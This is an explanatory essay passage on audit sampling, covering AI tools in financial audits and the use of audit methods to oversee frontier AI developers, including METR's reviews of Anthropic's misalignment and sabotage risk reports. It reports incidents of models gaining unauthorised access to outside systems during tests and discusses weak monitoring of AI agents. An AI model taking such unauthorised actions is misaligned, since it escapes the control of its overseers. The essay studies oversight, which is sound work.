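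Inspectors reported findings on revenue in 24% of the inspections that covered it, up from 19%, although it is one of the areas where firms have used analytics longest. Journal entry testing, another such area, was among the six areas inspected most often but not among the six with the most significant findings. Analytics may have helped there, but this is only weak evidence, because it may also be easier to satisfy an inspector about journal entries than about a valuation.

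Inspectors increasingly saw AI-enabled scoring of transactions and automated matching of evidence, but only limited use of generative AI, which produces text and other content in response to instructions. Almost all the inspected audits covered accounts for years ending between June 2024 and May 2025, so the finding lags behind current practice. By July 2026 some firms were using generative AI to carry out audit procedures and write up the results. The FRC planned to review how the largest firms control its use. It also noted that some companies' old, disconnected computer systems limit what the newer tools can do.

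### British guidance on generative and agentic AI

On 30 March 2026, the FRC published guidance on AI tools, which it described in *Innovative new guidance supports audit firm adoption of emerging AI technologies* (2026) as the first from any audit regulator. ACCA, an accountants' professional body, says in its summary, *FRC guidance on AI tools in audit engagements*, that the FRC was not responding to poor audits and that the human auditor remains accountable for the work.

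The FRC's *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026) also covers agentic AI, which can plan and carry out several steps towards a goal with some independence. It describes three ways a tool can harm an audit. The tool's output may be wrong, for example because a language model has invented a fact or left out an important clause. An auditor may misuse a correct output, such as by treating a list of the leases in some contracts as a full summary of those contracts. Or the firm's methods may let auditors rely on the output for more than it can prove.

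Agentic systems add a further danger because a small error in one step, such as misreading a contract, can grow as later steps build on it. A system may also drift from its goal if it repeatedly shortens its instructions to fit the limited amount of text a model can process at once.

The FRC suggests that firms reduce these risks through system design, testing before release, staff training, rules for use, and human review. It leaves the balance between these measures to the firm. For example, if a tool has performed very well in tests, people may not need to check its output as closely.

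One of the FRC's examples is an imaginary firm that uses AI to choose which sales contracts to test:

1. Software divides each contract into passages and labels them, so that the system can cite its sources.
2. A language model picks out passages that may signal a risk, such as terms on refunds or bonuses.
3. Where a passage needs interpretation, the model assesses it under a separate set of instructions. It asks a person if it is unsure.
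4. An ordinary program turns the results into a risk score for each contract.
5. The auditor tests every contract that scores above a set threshold.

No person checks each contract's classification. The firm tells auditors testing the high-scoring contracts to watch for signs that the low-scoring ones are riskier than expected. Testing a small random sample of the low-scoring contracts would give stronger evidence of their risk.

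### When an imperfect tool is better than a sample

The FRC accepts that a procedure that produces more errors may still be the better choice if it reduces overall audit risk. As with other full-population tests, the gain is largest when the problem is rare. Suppose 50 of a company's 5,000 contracts contain an unusual refund term, and there is a 20% chance that an AI tool misunderstands the term wherever it appears. A random sample of 60 contracts has about a 55% chance of including none of the 50, so the tool is the safer choice.

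If 500 of the contracts contain the term, the sample has only about a 0.2% chance of missing all of them, so it is safer than the tool. Firms therefore need to know how often a tool fails and whether it makes the same mistake throughout a population.

The FRC also points out that AI may cover a whole population but give less conclusive results about each item than traditional tests. For example, a model that reads every contract might flag 50 that appear to contain a refund term, while an auditor who reads one contract and questions the sales manager can find out what the term means.

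The FRC warns of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. This is a particular danger with language models because they can sound confident when they are wrong. Auditors may also learn to dismiss warnings from a tool that mostly produces false alarms. If software flags 90 of 100 false entries and auditors properly follow up only 60% of those 90, they will find 54, although tests of the software alone would still show a 90% detection rate.

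### KPMG's trial of an AI audit

In 2026 KPMG tried using AI agents throughout an audit in Britain instead of for separate tasks. Daily Pioneer's *KPMG runs first end-to-end AI audit of UK-listed firm*, which draws on a *Financial Times* report, describes how KPMG used more than 100 agents to examine the finances of an unnamed company in the FTSE 250, an index of medium-sized companies listed in London. Human auditors carried out the normal audit at the same time, and KPMG did not use the AI version to sign off the accounts.

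KPMG built its system of AI agents, called Project Exponential, in four months. Umesh (2026), in *KPMG trials AI agents to audit UK-listed FTSE 250 company*, reports that two partners, a director, senior managers and junior accountants developed and ran it. The agents gathered and analysed data, documented their work, proposed next steps and drafted findings.

Cath Burnet, KPMG's head of audit in Britain, said the AI agents went deeper than the human team in several areas and sometimes asked "better questions". They were also much faster at working through large data sets. *KPMG says AI auditors nearly as good as humans* (Ingham, 2026) quotes her as saying that the results matched the normal audit "in most cases". She added that AI could test complete populations where auditors might previously have taken samples, and that this gave "quite a different level of assurance".

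She is right about the coverage, but as with any full-population test, the added assurance depends on what evidence the agents checked each record against.

People had to do much of the work in KPMG's trial of AI agents. Kobie (2026), in *KPMG says AI asks "better questions" than auditors during trial scheme*, reports that staff told the agents what to do, supplied data from previous audits when needed, checked the work throughout and signed off the results. In one case an auditor had to step in when an agent failed to match regulations with the company's documents. Burnet said the trial had strengthened her view that audits need human judgement, and that she did not think AI would ever run one.

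The system recorded and time-stamped each interaction, down to single characters. A reviewer can use such a log to trace how an agent reached a conclusion, which is often difficult with a human auditor. The log does not show whether the conclusion is right, and with more than 100 agents there is a lot of it to read.

According to Kobie, Burnet said that KPMG could not yet extend the technology to thousands of audits. She also said that few companies had data clean enough for large-scale AI. The large British firms gave the FRC much the same reason in 2023 for continuing to use sampling.

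### How much the trial proves

KPMG built the system, ran both audits in the trial and told the press how they compared, and it has a commercial interest in being seen as a leader. Burnet volunteered some of the system's weaknesses, which makes her account more credible, but no outside body has confirmed it.

Agreement between the two audits is also weaker evidence of accuracy than it may seem. If they reached the same answer on 180 of 200 questions, nobody could tell which audit was right on the other 20 without knowing the correct answers. Both could also be wrong on some of the 180, since they examined the same company and the agents used information from earlier human audits. For example, the people and the agents might both have accepted a contract that a manager had forged.

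"Better questions" are valuable if they lead to better evidence. A question about an unusual payment might expose a fraud, or it might take the finance team a day to answer and reveal nothing. To compare the two audits properly, KPMG would need to count the misstatements each one found that the other missed, as well as the false alarms and hours of work in each audit.

Andy Hammond, PwC's global assurance leader, told the *Financial Times* that PwC has also run full AI audits alongside normal ones. His remark does not establish that PwC's results were similar to KPMG's.

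Daily Pioneer reports that KPMG declined to say whether AI would reduce its clients' fees. It also reports that the FRC warned that AI could threaten auditors' independence if they use the AI's findings to advise the companies they audit.

KPMG plans to extend the trial to as many as 20 larger audits. Even if all 20 went well, the true rate of serious failures could still be almost 14%, at 95% confidence. This assumes the 20 companies are typical, which they would not be if their data were unusually clean.

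## Financial audit as a model for auditing AI systems, 2020 to 2026

While accountants were trying out AI on company accounts, AI researchers were asking whether the methods of financial audit could be used to check AI. In 2020 Inioluwa Deborah Raji and colleagues, several of them at Google, proposed a way for companies to audit their own algorithms before release, drawing on practice in finance, aerospace and medical devices. This was internal audit, like the projects at AT&T and Siemens, so outsiders still had to trust the company's report of the result. Most later proposals call for an outside auditor.

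### What the proposals borrow

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets out the most detailed plan. Outside auditors would check the safety and security claims of companies that build the most capable ("frontier") AI systems, and compare each company's practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice. They would see confidential material, such as training processes, governance records and use of computing power, and publish a conclusion that outsiders could rely on.

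Under the plan, auditors would disclose their financial ties and wait before moving to or from a job in the industry. Standard terms would stop companies from shopping for a friendly auditor. An oversight body modelled on the PCAOB could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Brundage and colleagues also want alternatives to the financial audit practice of companies paying their own auditors.

Miles Brundage founded AVERI, an institute that promotes audits of AI systems. It had raised $7.5 million when The Decoder reported on its launch, some of it from employees of leading AI companies. Brundage described these donors as insiders who want more accountability. He may be right, but his own proposal would require an auditor with the same donors to disclose them.

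The plan has four levels of assurance. Level 1 matches the best current practice and relies heavily on what the company tells the auditor. Level 2, the near-term goal for the most advanced developers, requires more access to confidential information and covers the company as a whole. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. At level 4, the auditor could rule out any material deception by the company, which is more than the reasonable assurance that a financial audit provides.

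Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit of one system can give a wrong picture of the whole company. A developer may have a well-controlled public product alongside research models and internal tools with wider permissions. An auditor who examines only the product is in a similar position to Coopers & Lybrand, which judged Phar-Mor's 129 stores from four clean ones. The product may also change within days of the audit if the developer relaxes a filter or adds a tool. They therefore want audit findings to lapse when the assumptions behind them stop being true.

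In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that talk of auditing is premature. A financial auditor can compare accounts with detailed standards that determine, for example, which year a sale belongs in. In Cotra's view, AI companies' claims about the risk of losing control of their systems are too imprecise to verify or disprove, and nobody has a settled way to measure that risk. She wants outside investigators to produce new evidence and publish as much of it as possible so that other scientists can judge it.

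Financial auditors do not publish their working papers. Shareholders accept this partly because the auditors follow known standards and a regulator inspects their work. AI auditing has no comparable standards or inspections yet, so Cotra has a good case for publishing the evidence. Her objection applies less to narrow claims, such as a company's claim that two people approve every change to its monitoring software. An auditor can test a sample of those changes, just as an auditor would test the furniture maker's credit approvals.

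### Accounting firms and online platforms

Accounting firms already audit some algorithmic decisions under the European Union's Digital Services Act. The act requires independent audits of online platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. These audits examine, among other things, how well a platform limits illegal content and threats to elections, which depends on its decisions to remove posts, restrict them or leave them up.

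The EU's detailed rules use the vocabulary of the audit risk model, including inherent, control and detection risk. Detection risk here is the risk of missing misstatements that matter for judging whether the platform complied. Auditors must reach a reasonable level of assurance and justify the size and method of their samples.

*Doing Audits Right?* (Sekwenz, Gsenger and colleagues, 2025) compared the first risk assessments and audit reports. EY gave the most detail on sampling. It tested 25 items from populations of more than 250 and 10% of smaller populations, with a minimum of five items. If a sample of 25 contained an exception, EY tested at least 15 more, for a total of at least 40. Some British firms use the same numbers to test controls in financial audits.

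The other firms disclosed less. KPMG drew larger random samples where it thought a control was riskier. Deloitte used both statistical and non-statistical samples, and mentioned mathematical models for setting sample size but did not name them.

### What 25 moderation decisions can show

Suppose a platform makes 10 million moderation decisions a year, and an auditor checks 25 at random and finds them all correct. As in a financial audit, the upper limit on the error rate at 95% confidence is 11.3%, so about 1.1 million decisions could be wrong. EY's report on Snapchat gave a materiality threshold of 95% and an error margin of 5%. If that means EY would tolerate errors in 5% of cases, it needed to check at least 59 items and find no errors, not 25.

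Extending the sample after an exception weakens the test a little further. If the auditor finds one exception in 25 items, tests 15 more and accepts the control when those are clean, a control that fails 11.3% of the time passes in 7.6% of audits instead of 5%.

How much an auditor can learn from a sample of 25 depends on what is being tested. An automatic reply to users who report a post should work the same way every time unless someone changes the software, so 25 clean replies are fairly good evidence that it works. Deciding whether a post counts as hate speech takes a fresh judgement each time, so 25 correct decisions are weak evidence about the next thousand. Sekwenz and colleagues criticise EY's reports for not explaining which attributes the auditors tested or which risks they relate to. A reader therefore can't tell whether the auditors checked that decisions were right or only that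 someone had recorded a reason for them.

A small sample can also miss a serious failure that affects one group of users. If 1% of a platform's decisions concern posts in one language, and moderators get all of those decisions wrong, a random sample of 25 decisions has a 78% chance of including none of them.

### Sampling by language, date and risk

Sekwenz and colleagues recommend designing a separate sample for each risk. To study threats to an election, the auditor should draw posts from the weeks before the vote, and samples should cover every member state and language. To show that moderators are wrong less than 5% of the time in each of the EU's 24 official languages, the auditor would need 59 items per language with no errors, or 1,416 in all. If two people each spend five minutes on every item, the review takes 236 hours, a modest amount of work for a platform with 45 million users.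 The work multiplies as the auditor adds risks and types of content, and Sekwenz and colleagues cite a warning that the groups can become too small to interpret.

They also distinguish posts collected before moderation from those still visible afterwards. An auditor who samples only visible posts can find illegal content that moderators missed but not lawful content they wrongly deleted, just as an auditor who samples recorded sales cannot find unrecorded ones. Delay makes the problem worse. They cite research on Twitter that found the number of posts still available fell by about 2% a month, so an auditor who collected them a year later would miss more than a fifth.

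Because reviewers disagree about what breaks the rules, the study wants at least two people to classify each item using written definitions. Experts would settle the disagreements, and the auditor would report how often the reviewers agreed. One measure the study suggests is Cohen's kappa, which allows for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

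Suppose two reviewers each want to remove 10 of 100 posts and agree on 90 of the 100. They would agree on 82 by chance (0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82), so κ is 0.08 / 0.18, or 0.44. They agree on only five of the 15 posts that at least one of them wanted to remove. When reviewers differ this much, an auditor cannot say with confidence which of the platform's decisions were errors.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

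Outside checks on frontier developers are less formal. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has reviewed several of the reports in which the AI company Anthropic argues that its models pose little risk of catastrophe. Anthropic gave METR redacted and unredacted drafts and other material for the *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Brundage and colleagues count a METR review of Anthropic's sabotage report among the first audits at their level 1.

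Some of this work resembles ordinary auditing. In a later review, METR (2026) found that Anthropic had counted a missing reply to a staff survey as a negative one. METR agreed, partly because of evidence that appeared after the model's release, that the risk of the model automating research with catastrophic results was very low, but it judged Anthropic's evidence inadequate to establish this.

In October 2026 METR turned to misalignment, the danger that a model acts on goals its developers did not intend. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that severe undetected misalignment is very unlikely, and that if it existed, safeguards would be somewhat likely to prevent a catastrophe. This argument has the same structure as the audit risk model and the same weakness, which is that the probabilities it combines may not be independent. Suppose the chance of such misalignment is 2% and the safeguards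 fail 40% of the time. The combined risk is 0.8% only if the 40% applies to misalignment that has already escaped Anthropic's tests. The failure rate for such misalignment may be higher, because a problem that is hard to find in testing may also be hard to notice in use.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* only on Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but removed nothing, and METR did not change its conclusions during the publication process.

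The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and less because of the safeguards or training. They found the report far from adequate for ruling out misalignment with confidence, and doubted that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. The internal version contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one, and these made the reviewers think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

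A financial auditor who has seen only management's account of the evidence has no basis for a clean opinion. Jurkovic and colleagues gave a best guess instead of a clean opinion, and explained what the guess depended on. This is more useful to the public than silence, but much weaker than an audit.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive access similar to an employee's. The first results, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), appeared in November. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose where they depended on redacted information, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was protecting information that could help other developers move faster. Although METR had more access than before, the public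 had to take more of its reasoning on trust, which Cotra had hoped to avoid.

METR still reported a disagreement in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It accepted that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's threshold for an early warning.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is too small, that Anthropic can revoke its access, and that its staff would probably fail the independence rules for accountants. METR itself discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Anthropic says evaluators should hold no equity in the company and should not depend on it, but these conditions do not cover friendships. Gyges's point about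 access is stronger still. The law requires listed companies to have an audit, and a company that obstructs its auditor risks losing its clean opinion. If a developer turns away a voluntary evaluator, the evaluator can only report the refusal, and the terms of access may prevent it from doing so.

### How AI logs differ from ledgers

A developer's logs of what its AI systems have done lack several things that auditors rely on when they sample a ledger.

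In monetary-unit sampling, an invoice's recorded value determines its chance of selection and limits how far it can be overstated. AI actions have no such value, and a short command to delete a database may do more damage than a million routine answers. An auditor could give each action a risk score, based for instance on whether it can move money or change code, and select actions in proportion to their scores. But the scores are estimates, and a dangerous action with a low score is as hard to catch as an understated debt, because both are unlikely to be selected.

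AI auditing also has no agreed materiality threshold. Financial auditors argue about whether to use 2.0% or 2.5% of earnings, but they are applying either figure to the same accounts and the same kind of harm to investors. Nobody has established how many unauthorised actions by an AI system would be material, and the number must depend on what the actions were. Harms from these actions do not offset each other the way an overstatement and an understatement in the same account may.

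Completeness is harder still to check, because AI logs usually have no independent total to compare them with. Touche Ross could compare Equity Funding's loan file with its ledger, and a gap of $65 million showed that the file was incomplete. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes what can happen without such a total. The company searched about 141,000 transcripts of security tests in which it believed its models could have reached the internet, and found three incidents of unauthorised access to outside systems. It had missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident, and staff noticed the omission only while assembling files for METR. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as serious.

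Computing power might serve as a partial control total. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine how a company allocates its hardware, because an unexplained gap could mean that the company does not understand its own activities or is trying to mislead them. If the logs account for 97% of the computing a developer has paid for, the auditor can ask about the other 3%. A close match would not prove that the logs are complete, because even a small amount of computing can matter.

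Auditors can confirm some of an AI system's actions with a cloud provider, customer or website owner, which may have its own record of what the system did there. But when a model works entirely inside the developer's systems, there is no outside party like the bank that told EY that Wirecard was not its customer. Asking the model would not substitute for outside confirmation, just as asking Scott Sullivan did not at WorldCom.

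### When one action is too many

An error rate is a useful measure when errors are common and each does limited harm. For a rare and serious action, it demands enormous samples. To support a claim that fewer than 1 in 100,000 records contain such an action, at 95% confidence, an auditor needs

*n* = 3.0 / 0.00001 = 300,000

clean records, chosen at random. At five minutes each, reading them would take 25,000 hours, or more than 15 years for one person. Even then, a rate just below the limit would allow about 4,800 bad records among 481 million. If there were only four, a random sample of 300,000 would have about one chance in 400 of including any of them.

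The reader also has to recognise a bad record. If the reader misses half of the bad records, the auditor needs 600,000 apparently clean records to support the same claim. Using AI to read the logs saves time but adds errors. MINT Research's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026) reports that when METR and the nonprofit Redwood Research investigated a hacking incident involving OpenAI's agents, the AI systems they used for analysis repeatedly omitted evidence and made mistakes. The major findings emerged only after OpenAI supplied more complete data.

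A clean sample of last month's records also does not guarantee next month's behaviour. The furniture maker's sales for a finished year stay the same after the audit, but a developer may replace the model the following week. Investors mainly want an auditor to check whether last year's accounts are right, while people worried about AI want to know what a system will do next, and the logs are only one kind of evidence for that.

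### Which methods carry over

Sampling still works well for controls that operate often. An auditor can test whether staff review changes to a monitoring system by checking 59 randomly selected approvals, if a failure rate just under 5% would be tolerable. Where one failure could be disastrous, the auditor should check every case.

Treating high-risk records as key items partly solves the problem of rarity. Suppose a developer's agents take a million actions in a month, and 2,000 of them could alter the company's security settings. The auditor can examine all 2,000 and a random sample of 300 from the rest. If the 300 are clean, the auditor can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the remaining actions are bad. There could still be almost 10,000 bad actions among them, but the sample gives some check on whether the developer has put dangerous actions in the low-risk group.

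Auditors can also measure how well people or software read the logs by adding records with known problems. If a reader finds the problems in all 59 records of a random sample, it probably misses fewer than 5% of problems of that kind. As with the errors that researchers planted in ledgers, the result does not extend to kinds of problems that nobody included.

An AI audit can also benefit from covering a fixed period, as a set of accounts covers a financial year. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI from 16 February to 16 March. For misalignment, METR (2026) considers regular assessments of a whole company much more promising than a review of one model at its release. Company-wide assessments can include models the company uses internally and has never released.

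The frauds of the past half-century also suggest that the evaluator should choose the records without telling the company beforehand, and take them directly from the system that created them. If the company refuses, the evaluator needs the right to publish the refusal and to withhold any assurance that depends on the missing records.
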